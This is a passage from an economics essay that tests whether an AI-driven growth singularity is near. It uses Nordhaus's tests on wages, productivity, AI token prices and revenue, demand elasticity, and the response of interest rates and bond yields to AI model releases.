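Capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock can both rise for reasons unrelated to a singularity, such as higher rents or optimistic investors. But a singularity is by definition an acceleration of growth, so output per hour of work must eventually grow faster too. In Nordhaus's model, wages must also grow faster. Two of his tests are for these accelerations, and they serve as a check on the tests based on prices and shares.

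### Why pay accelerates while labour's share shrinks

In the constant-elasticity formula, the competitive wage is

wage = (1 − b) × (Y/L)^(1/σ).

Dividing the wage by output per worker gives labour's share:

labour's share = (1 − b) × (Y/L)^(1/σ − 1).

With σ at 1.25, the exponents are 0.8 and −0.2, so a rise in output per worker raises the wage but lowers labour's share. Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year and earns 60% of it. If better computers raise output per worker tenfold, the wage rises from $60,000 to about $379,000, while labour's share falls to 38%. Workers gain because they have more effective capital to work with, but capital's income grows faster than wages. When growth in output per worker speeds up, so does wage growth.

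In simple displacement, automation raises the weight of capital, b, so the wage falls unless output rises enough to make up for it. Suppose labour's share again falls from 60% to 38%, but output per worker rises by only 58%. The wage then stays at $60,000, and it would fall if output rose by any less. An economist who looked only at labour's share could not tell this economy from the one in which pay rose sixfold.

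| Cause | Output per hour | Real wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching singularity (σ above one) | Accelerates | Accelerates, but less than output per hour | Falls |
| Displacement with small gains in output | Grows at an ordinary pace | Stagnates or falls | Falls |
| Cheap computing with σ below one | Levels off | Levels off | Rises |
| General progress that favours neither input | Accelerates | Accelerates equally | Stays the same |

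Average pay can hide large differences between workers. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium for it. Calculating machines ended the demand for their skill. If computers ended the demand for all unskilled labor while skilled pay rose sharply, growth in average pay could accelerate even though many people were earning less.

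### The record to 2014

Economists measure productivity either as output per hour or as multifactor productivity, which leaves out the growth that comes from using more capital. In Nordhaus's model, output per worker grows at the rate

α × (h + growth of capital per worker).

If statisticians don't count better quality as additional capital, multifactor productivity grows at αh, where α is capital's share of income and h is the rate at which capital's quality improves. With h at 10%, that is 0.5% a year when capital earns 5% of income and 8% when it earns 80%. Because capital's share can't exceed 100%, multifactor productivity growth can't exceed 10% in this example, while growth in output per worker has no limit. If statisticians do count better quality as additional capital, as they try to with computers, even less of the acceleration appears in multifactor productivity. Output per hour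 is therefore the safer measure, although an ordinary investment boom can also raise it for a while.

Nordhaus rated the productivity test as clearly negative. US multifactor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, without accelerating. In his longer series, which starts in 1890, growth picked up from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. Growth averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014.

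Wages did not accelerate either. Real hourly compensation (wages plus benefits) grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013.

Pay growth slowed after 2000, just as capital's share began to rise, which weakens the positive result of the capital-share test. A falling labour share with slowing wage growth fits displacement or growing market power better than an approaching singularity. Labour's share fell by roughly 0.8% of its value each year, but even if it had stayed constant, pay would have grown by only about 1.9% a year, about as fast as in 1960–1990.

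### Progress missing from the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that productivity was growing rapidly but that economists lacked a good way to measure what Silicon Valley was producing.

His objection is plausible because real output is spending divided by a price index, so it omits any quality improvement that the index misses. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics told Nordhaus that they made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones in 2016. Free services such as maps and search engines are even harder to count because they have no price to record.

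Nordhaus accepted that such gains exist but tried to show that they are small. He started from Varian's estimate that the number of photographs people take worldwide had risen 20-fold, and roughly valued the benefit to Americans at $25 billion a year in 2015. That was about a tenth of consumer spending on phones, telecommunications and internet access, which made up 2.3% of all consumption. If the whole benefit had appeared over ten years, it would have added about 0.02 percentage points a year to consumption growth.

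Statisticians introduce another error if they add new goods to the price index only after the steepest price declines. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the late inclusion of mobile phones had biased the price index for telecommunications by about two percentage points a year. Nordhaus calculated that an error of this size would reduce measured annual growth in total consumption by 0.05 percentage points.

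He valued the time that people spent on free internet services at about 0.7% of GDP. The productivity test measures growth, and this value would have added about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth if all of it had appeared within a decade. Much of it is also the value of leisure, which GDP excludes whether or not people spend it online.

His main reply is that businesses buy most information technology, so hidden progress should show up in the productivity of the industries that use it. He examined multifactor productivity in individual industries for 1987–2014, concentrating on those whose output is easy to measure. Only computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of about 8% a year. Growth did not generally accelerate in other industries, and those where it accelerated most included fishing as well as data processing.

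This reply works for services that businesses use up, but less well for equipment and software bought as investments. GDP counts investment as final output, so understating the fall in computer prices makes measured GDP growth too low even if no consumer buys a computer. Suppose businesses invest 4% of GDP in information technology and the official figures understate its price decline by ten percentage points a year. Measured GDP growth would be up to 0.4 percentage points too low. The error would be smaller if many of the machines were imported, because GDP subtracts imports.

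Nordhaus's estimate for consumer purchases also contains an arithmetic error. He assumed, as an upper bound, that the statistics understate productivity growth by 10% a year for information technology worth 2.5% of GDP. The working paper and the 2017 draft both give the effect on overall productivity growth as 0.025% a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much.

Nordhaus wrote that the smaller figure hardly makes a dent in the productivity slowdown, but the correct figure, 0.25 percentage points, would nearly close the gap between multifactor productivity growth in 2000–2014 (1.0%) and its average since 1949 (1.3%), provided that earlier statistics had no such error. The test would still not turn positive, so the 2021 article's conclusion that the singularity is not near holds with either figure.

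Measurement error would have to keep getting worse to hide an acceleration in growth, because a constant error lowers measured growth by the same amount every year. To hide a one-point rise in overall growth, statisticians would have to understate progress in goods worth 2.5% of GDP by an additional 40 percentage points a year.

Nakamura (2020), in *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S*, argues that mismeasurement of growth and prices has worsened this century and may explain why the US economy seems to have stagnated. He points out that share values, profits and investment in intangible assets such as software are high relative to income, although output has not grown fast enough to justify them. This evidence is indirect, because market power would also raise profits and share values without any unmeasured output.

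### Productivity in 2026

US productivity growth has recovered from its slump but is not accelerating. Output per hour in non-farm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates swing widely, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%, equal to the average since 1947.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Sector |
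|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | Business |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | Business |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | Business |
| 2024 | 3.2% | Non-farm business |
| 2025 | 2.3% | Non-farm business |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | Non-farm business |

The three longer averages come from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Parkiet's Polish-language report *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) and include the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November revisions. Growth since 2023 has been one percentage point faster than in 2005–2022, but slower than in the internet boom, which did not lead to a singularity. Growth has slowed again since 2024.

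Output per hour can rise because people work harder and machines run longer. If a factory adds a night shift, its machines produce more without getting better. As the economics newsletter The Overshoot explains, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco try to remove such effects, along with those of more capital and better-qualified workers. The remainder is utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity (total factor productivity is another name for multifactor productivity).

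This measure fell by 0.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Averaging its quarterly figures gives the following breakdown of growth in business output per hour:

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and better-qualified workers | +0.9 |
| More intensive use of labour and capital | +1.5 |
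| Utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity | −0.4 |
| Output per hour | +2.0 |

More intensive use thus accounts for three quarters of the year's growth, but use can't keep intensifying indefinitely, because machines can't run more than 24 hours a day. The estimate is uncertain, since nobody observes effort directly and the quarterly series does not correct for imperfect competition. It also dates from August, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised second-quarter productivity growth in non-farm business from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%. That revision alone would add less than 0.2 percentage points to growth over the year, leaving the adjusted measure below zero.

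The breakdown also gives a rough idea of AI's contribution. The 0.9 points for capital and qualifications include servers and software that help people work faster, but also buildings, vehicles and education, so AI equipment probably accounts for only part of the total. If AI also helped firms organise work better, the gain should appear in total factor productivity, where other changes must have more than offset it. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, a May 2026 letter from the San Francisco Fed, likewise concludes that workers have better tools but that the AI investment boom has not yet brought broader gains.

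Those gains could still come. The letter compares the mixed signals with those of the early 1990s, before productivity took off. Fortune (2026) similarly points to the long delay between heavy investment in computers from the 1970s and the later rise in efficiency. It quotes the letter's warning that the start of a high-growth period is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight". The comparison supports hope for another boom like that of 1996–2004, when growth reached 3.3%, but not for growth near 20%.

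### Pay in 2026

Real hourly compensation in non-farm business rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as The Tribune also reports. This official figure adjusts pay for consumer prices. Nordhaus's test compares pay with the price of output instead, because employers weigh wages against what their products sell for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the data for both measures in August, covering all business up to the second quarter:

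| Period | Output per hour | Pay relative to consumer prices | Pay relative to output prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +3.0% | +2.4% | +3.3% |
| 2025 | +2.2% | +1.7% | +2.0% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +2.1% | −0.2% | −1.1% |
| Average per year since 2017 | +2.1% | +1.0% | +1.3% |

The last column and the averages are calculated from the Bureau's pay and price indexes. In 2024, pay adjusted for output prices rose faster than productivity, so labour's share increased. Pay growth then slowed and turned negative, whereas an approaching singularity would make it accelerate.

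Since 2017, pay relative to output prices has grown a little faster than in 2000–2013 but more slowly than in the four decades before 2000. Productivity growth has been close to its long-run average, so the slow growth in pay mostly reflects a falling labour share. This again fits displacement or market power better than a singularity.

The latest year looks even more like displacement, but surging prices may again be the cause. If so, pay should catch up and labour's share should recover once inflation slows. If pay still lags behind output per hour after several years of stable prices, displacement or market power becomes the more likely explanation.

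## The price of AI services and what buyers spend on them

Nordhaus's data on consumer spending end in 2013, long before businesses began paying for AI models. AI services now have prices and published revenues, so we can run the substitution test on AI. If AI gets cheaper and its share of spending rises, the test gives a σ above one. While AI is a tiny share of all spending, σ is nearly equal to the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

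### Three prices for the same service

Businesses usually pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. They pay for the tokens the model reads and those it writes, including the intermediate steps that "reasoning" models write before they answer.

Suppose a company uses AI to answer tax questions, and that this year's small model is as good as last year's best one. The numbers are made up:

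| | Last year's best model | This year's best model | This year's small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $8 | $1 |
| Tokens per question | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per question | 2 cents | 16 cents | 0.2 cents |

The price per token of the best model has fallen by 20%, and the price of last year's capability has fallen by 90%. But the cost of a completed task has risen eightfold for a company that always uses the best model, because that model produces ten times as many tokens per task.

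To judge whether AI could replace workers, we need to compare its cost per task with a wage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models cost more per task mainly because they now complete longer tasks. At the task length where the best models succeed half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a person, and this ratio has not risen as models improved. An employer would still have to find and redo the failed half.

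### How fast the price of capability has fallen

Most researchers track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. According to *The Jevons Machine*, Epoch AI's median estimate across benchmarks is that the price per token falls 50-fold each year, or 200-fold each year in data since January 2024. These estimates vary greatly with the benchmark and score chosen, and they do not account for changes in the number of tokens a model needs.

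In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated cost by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark. The cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, but only about half as fast for all models. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

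Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given score roughly threefold a year, and they attribute the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Competition can lower prices only until profit margins are gone, so part of the decline is temporary.

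*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) builds a hedonic index, like the one economists made for computer chips, from 21,024 list prices and a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). A matched-model index, which follows each model's own price, fell by only 7% a year. It misses most of the improvement because AI developers, like Intel with its chips, introduce better models at about the same price as the old ones and rarely cut the old prices.

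A 40% fall is far smaller than the other estimates, partly because Zhu averages over all models on sale, including those that hardly anyone buys. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, he finds a fall of 86% a year if every model counts equally, and 95% if popular models count for more. The capability scale is also uncertain, because some benchmark questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Without six suspect benchmarks, the main estimate is 29% instead of 40%.

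Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of completed tasks fell or rose. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to assume that it also applied to earlier months. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, which matches a figure that Zhu cites from Emberson and Roodman for the cost of completing tasks since 2023. His task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's figure, too few to confirm or refute it.

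| Estimate | Price measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier median | Token price at a fixed benchmark score | 50-fold (98%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold (40%) |

### What buyers pay per token

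The average price that buyers pay need not fall when a given level of capability gets cheaper, because they can switch to better models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. They found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant. A later version of their article, quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, shows that buyers upgraded during 2025, as the median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

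Ramp issues payment cards to American companies and can see what many of them spend on AI. The average price these companies paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Developers had cut list prices, in one case by 80%. Some of the fall also reflects lower quality, because companies had moved to simpler models. The most advanced models' share of usage dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

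An average price is also easy to mistake for total spending. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing an index from the data company Silicon Data. It called this an example of Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. But the index measures the average price paid per million tokens, as Salas explains in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*. If it doubles, buyers are paying twice as much per token, but their total spending also depends on how many tokens they buy.

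### AI revenue as a share of the economy

Revenue is a better measure of spending. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), citing the same filing, reports $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025.

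OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not yet listed its shares. It told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

The table compares these revenues with a world GDP of $117.2 trillion, the figure in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026).

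| Revenue | Amount | Basis | Relative to world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing | 0.004% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | Company filing | 0.058% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $35 billion | Press report of a company forecast | 0.030% |

If Anthropic sells as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the two companies will take in about $85 billion in 2026, or 0.07% of world GDP. This total leaves out Google and other sellers, and it counts some money twice because software companies buy tokens and resell them as part of their own products. Either way, AI revenue is still small compared with investment in data centres.

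In Nordhaus's demand model, AI with a share of 0.07% would add about 0.04 percentage points a year to world growth if its price fell at Zhu's rate, and about 0.2 points if it fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate. Both figures count the whole price decline as productivity growth, although some of it comes from lower profit margins.

The demand effect also has a much higher ceiling for AI than the 10% a year in Nordhaus's example. If AI prices fell at Zhu's rate, growth would pass 20% once AI made up about 36% of spending, even if nothing else improved. At Epoch AI's rate, the share needed would be about 7%. But AI's share would have to grow 100- to 500-fold from today's level to reach these thresholds, while its price kept falling just as fast.

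### Why rising spending does not prove elastic demand

Spending on AI has risen while prices have fallen, as we would expect if demand is elastic. *The Jevons Machine* cites figures from the software company CloudZero showing that companies' spending on generative AI rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2025. If we ignore the growth of the economy, the formula from the test of consumer spending gives a σ of 1.3 if prices fell 50-fold, 1.5 if they fell 13-fold and 3.3 if they fell 40%.

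All three results are above one because the formula attributes the whole increase in spending to price, as it did for the internet after 1990. AI is still gaining new users, as the internet was then. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October 2026, according to Freedom Bunker.

Existing customers contributed even more to Anthropic's growth. Financial Express reports that the company's revenue over twelve months rose about 13-fold, while customers from a year earlier increased their spending about ninefold. If the ninefold figure covers all of these customers, they account for about two thirds of the later revenue. Lower prices could explain some of their increased spending, but so could better models and new uses.

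The timing suggests that falling prices were not the main reason spending grew. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the spring of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion (Understanding AI, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026), but Zhu's index did not fall between January and July. Anthropic's customers also paid nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI's. Zhu's index should count a better model as a price cut, but only if benchmarks capture the improvement. A model that becomes reliable enough for companies to use on large software projects may score only slightly higher on them.

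Later in the year, prices fell but spending hardly rose. Ramp's customers spent 42% more on tokens in July than in June, but their spending grew by only 1.5% over August and September combined. Between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's average price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22%. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Ramp's chief economist attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices, because the number of tokens kept rising. If demand were highly elastic even in the short run, lower prices should have raised spending instead.

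### Direct estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from daily price changes on OpenRouter, where several providers often sell the same model. They compared providers of the same model, which holds quality constant, to see how many more tokens a provider sold after its price fell relative to the others. They found an elasticity just above one.

The elasticity for AI as a whole is probably lower in the short run. A provider that cuts its price attracts customers from other providers of the same model, but not if they all cut prices together. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run. They call their estimates preliminary, because providers may also change prices in response to demand.

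We can make a rougher estimate for the market from Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). In October 2026, AI spending rose by 1.65% while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%. If all of this spending was on tokens, customers bought about 29% more of them, which implies a price elasticity of about 1.07. The true response to price could be smaller, because new customers and new uses also increased the number of tokens.

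Over several years, the elasticity could be much higher than in these estimates. A company can use more tokens the day after a price cut, but it needs months to build a product around cheap AI or reorganise its work. But companies could also run out of valuable uses. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, suggests that many business tasks don't need a more capable model. Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reports that he said in November that Jevons paradox had stopped holding over the previous two months, but that this might not be permanent.

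### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin applied the elasticity argument to computing a decade before Nordhaus. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), published on Crooked Timber, he argued that growth could continue at around 3% only if the elasticity of demand for computing was very close to one, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Quiggin (2026) reposted the essay with a new introduction, adding that the elasticity has been close enough to one for decades to keep information technology's share broadly constant.

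US data since 2000 roughly support him. Even after the AI boom, investment in information equipment and software was only slightly higher relative to GDP in early 2026 than at its peak in 2000. But over a longer period, from 1950 to 2013, information and communication technology's share of US national income rose more than sixfold.

A constant share for computers does not by itself show an elasticity near one, because new uses such as spreadsheets and the web also raised demand. An elasticity well below one, combined with a steady supply of new uses, could have produced the same share. If only prices had affected demand, a constant share would be strong evidence, because official computer prices fell about 8,000-fold between 1959 and 2012. An elasticity of 1.1 would then have raised spending on computers relative to other spending 2.5-fold, and an elasticity of 0.9 would have lowered it by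 about 60%.

The knife-edge is also less sharp for computers than Quiggin suggests. Even at a σ of 1.25, computers would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending, so growth can look normal for generations. The edge is sharper for AI because its price falls faster. At the same σ, AI's share of all spending would rise from 0.07% to half in about 57 years at Zhu's rate of price decline and in about 11 years at Epoch AI's.

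Quiggin writes that superintelligent agents could take over the economy, or AI could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" because spending on tokens seems to be levelling off, but adds that no one can tell for sure.

In the newest data, AI spending has grown much more slowly since July but has not fallen. Ramp's customers spent more on AI in October than in any previous month, though only 1.65% more than in September. Token spending rose by 8.9% over the 30 days to 23 October, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*, so the growth rate depends on which days one compares.

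Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but its sales could still have levelled off after July, because a jump that month followed by flat sales would have left the whole quarter far above the previous one. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% during the quarter, which is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. However, that figure includes consumers and foreign customers, whom Ramp does not cover.

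Ramp's data are also sensitive to the decisions of a few companies, since 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* acknowledges that the sample of token users leans towards technology companies.

So far, company spending resembles Quiggin's second future. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The median company spent about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% spent about $10,200. But AI can spread quickly to other work, as it did in customer support, whose share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

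Ramp's economists also looked for signs that AI was working without people, which should spread its use more evenly across the week. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. The economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. AI could still be replacing labour, because one employee with AI may now do work that used to take several.

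## Interest rates and share prices

Bond and share prices depend on what investors expect over the coming decades, whereas AI companies' revenue measures what buyers already spend. If investors expect a singularity, bond and share prices should move before output or income does. Interest rates are a clearer signal than share prices because theory links them directly to growth in the whole economy.

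### Why expected growth raises interest rates

A nurse who earns $50,000 and expects to earn $500,000 in ten years has little reason to save. She would rather borrow and spend some of the future income now. If most people expect to get richer this quickly, many want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to save.

The size of the effect depends on how much less an extra dollar is worth to a richer person. Let θ be the percentage by which that value falls when consumption rises by 1%. (The symbol stood for computers' share of the capital stock earlier.) Suppose a household saves a dollar today and gets back 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. If consumption grows at a rate g, each of next year's dollars is worth less by a factor of (1 + g)^θ. Impatience, or time preference, lowers its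 value further. The household is content with its saving if

1 + r = (1 + time preference) × (1 + g)^θ,

which is approximately

r = time preference + θ × growth.

Under the Ramsey rule, the interest rate equals the rate of time preference plus θ times the growth rate of consumption, where θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. With a time preference of 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%. With θ at 2, the same increase in growth raises the interest rate from 5% to 41%.

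Long-term bonds turn this into a forecast, because their yields reflect the interest rates that investors expect over the whole life of the bond. Suppose investors are certain that growth will jump from 2% to 20% in 20 years. With θ at 1, a 30-year bond then covers 20 years at 3% and ten years at 21%, and compounding these gives a yield of 8.7% today. If investors are unsure about the jump, the yield rises much less:

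| Chance that growth jumps to 20% in 20 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 8.7% |

Bond yields rise only slightly at first as a singularity becomes more likely. A bond pays a fixed sum, which is worth most to its owner if growth stays ordinary, so its price depends mostly on that possibility. A 10% chance of a singularity adds only 0.3 percentage points to the yield, and many other things can move yields by that much.

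An expected risk of human extinction would also raise rates, since people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every year, the rate would be about one percentage point higher. High rates therefore can't show whether investors expect abundance or extinction, but low rates are evidence that they expect neither. If people expect a disaster that they would survive, they want savings to live on afterwards, so they pay more for safe bonds today and yields fall.

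### The return on capital in Nordhaus's model

In an earlier draft of his singularity paper, Nordhaus says that interest rates and returns on capital fall to zero as growth accelerates. This contradicts the Ramsey rule and also seems to contradict his own growth model.

Under competition, capital earns the share α of output. Dividing that income by the capital stock and subtracting wear gives

return on capital = α × Y/K − δ.

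If σ is above one, capital's share of income (α) and output per unit of capital (Y/K) both rise, and so does the return on capital. Suppose capital starts with 30% of income, annual output is a third of the capital stock, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The return then starts at 5%.

When growth reaches 20% and capital's share reaches 80%, with labour constant and computers improving by 10% a year, capital must be growing by 15%, because 0.8 × (10% + 15%) = 20%. Investment must also replace the 5% of capital that wears out each year, so it has to equal 20% of the capital stock. If people save a fifth of output, a year's output must equal the capital stock. The return on capital is therefore 0.8 × 1 − 0.05, or 75% a year.

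Each unit of computing earns less as computing becomes abundant, but if σ is above one, its earnings never fall below a fixed level. Since a dollar buys 10% more computing every year, earnings per dollar keep rising. Even if owners also lose money as better machines make theirs obsolete, that loss stays constant.

In Nordhaus's model, a return on capital that falls to zero is a sign of stagnation rather than an approaching singularity. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below one, capital's share of income (α) shrinks towards zero while output per unit of capital (Y/K) settles at a constant level. Capital then eventually earns too little to cover depreciation.

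The 75% return is far above the 21% that the Ramsey rule gives for the same growth rate, because Nordhaus fixes the saving rate instead of letting households choose it. Households offered 75% would want to save much more than a fifth of their income, which would speed up growth further. The return rises as the singularity approaches whether the saving rate is fixed or chosen.

### What long-term rates imply about investors' beliefs

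*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using long-term real interest rates to forecast advanced AI. It considers AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, and shows that real rates should rise in both cases. A later version replaces "asset pricing" in the title with "real interest rates".

The argument from interest rates needs evidence that expected growth raises them. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which pay a fixed return on top of inflation, tended to be followed by faster economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. These comparisons contain less information than the number of data points suggests, because the growth periods overlap. The British series, the longest, runs from 1985 to 2022 and so covers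 fewer than two separate 20-year periods.

Chow and colleagues therefore also looked at changes in economists' long-term growth forecasts, and at surges in patents that should raise expected growth but have little to do with other influences on interest rates. They added ordinary bonds from a data set covering 89 countries, estimating real rates by subtracting professional forecasts of inflation from the bonds' yields. With each method, higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates.

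Some earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between growth and interest rates, often using short-term rates. Over a few years, high interest rates can slow growth by making borrowing expensive, which hides the effect of expected growth on rates. Chow and colleagues therefore rely on long-term rates. Even so, their evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth, and no bond market has ever priced in growth of 20% or 30%.

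When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in an online post in 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates make it unlikely that investors confidently expected a singularity, but as the example above shows, investors could still have seen a 10% chance of one.

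Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations have yet to appear in interest rates.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how rates change around AI news. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, yields on US government bonds should react to these releases, even though the bonds have no direct connection to AI.

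Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because some outsiders had tried the models early. MIT Sloan reports that an earlier version of the study covered only 15 dates from five companies. That version also found that yields fell.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each date to 15 after. After a correction for testing many maturities, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With windows twice as long, the figure rises to 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

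The windows also overlap heavily. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell within about four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases with a regression, but they assume that yields respond to each one in the same way.

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to distinguish good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases with good news, and this result is stronger than the one for all releases. It remained significant under the random-date test with the longer windows. It also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

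The Ramsey rule predicts the opposite if good AI news raises expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi originally suggested that investors had lowered their expectations for consumption growth, or had come to see extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance as less likely.

The revised paper estimates how large these changes in belief would have to be. With θ at 2, an average release would have reduced expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by θ. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, which is most of an ordinary 2% growth rate. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

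There is also evidence that fading fears of extinction do not fully explain the changes in bond prices around the releases. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should affect both prices in the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. The difference is only marginally significant, and it could mean that investors expected AI to lower inflation.

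The direction in which yields move may also depend on whether the model is open or closed. The 30 releases came from companies whose leading models are closed, meaning outsiders can't download them. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. The effect of AI news as a whole may therefore be smaller than the study of closed models suggests.

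### How rates could fall while growth accelerates

The Ramsey rule describes an economy in which everyone shares in growth. If AI made shareholders rich but threatened wages, workers would have good reason to save more, and their demand for safe bonds could push interest rates down.

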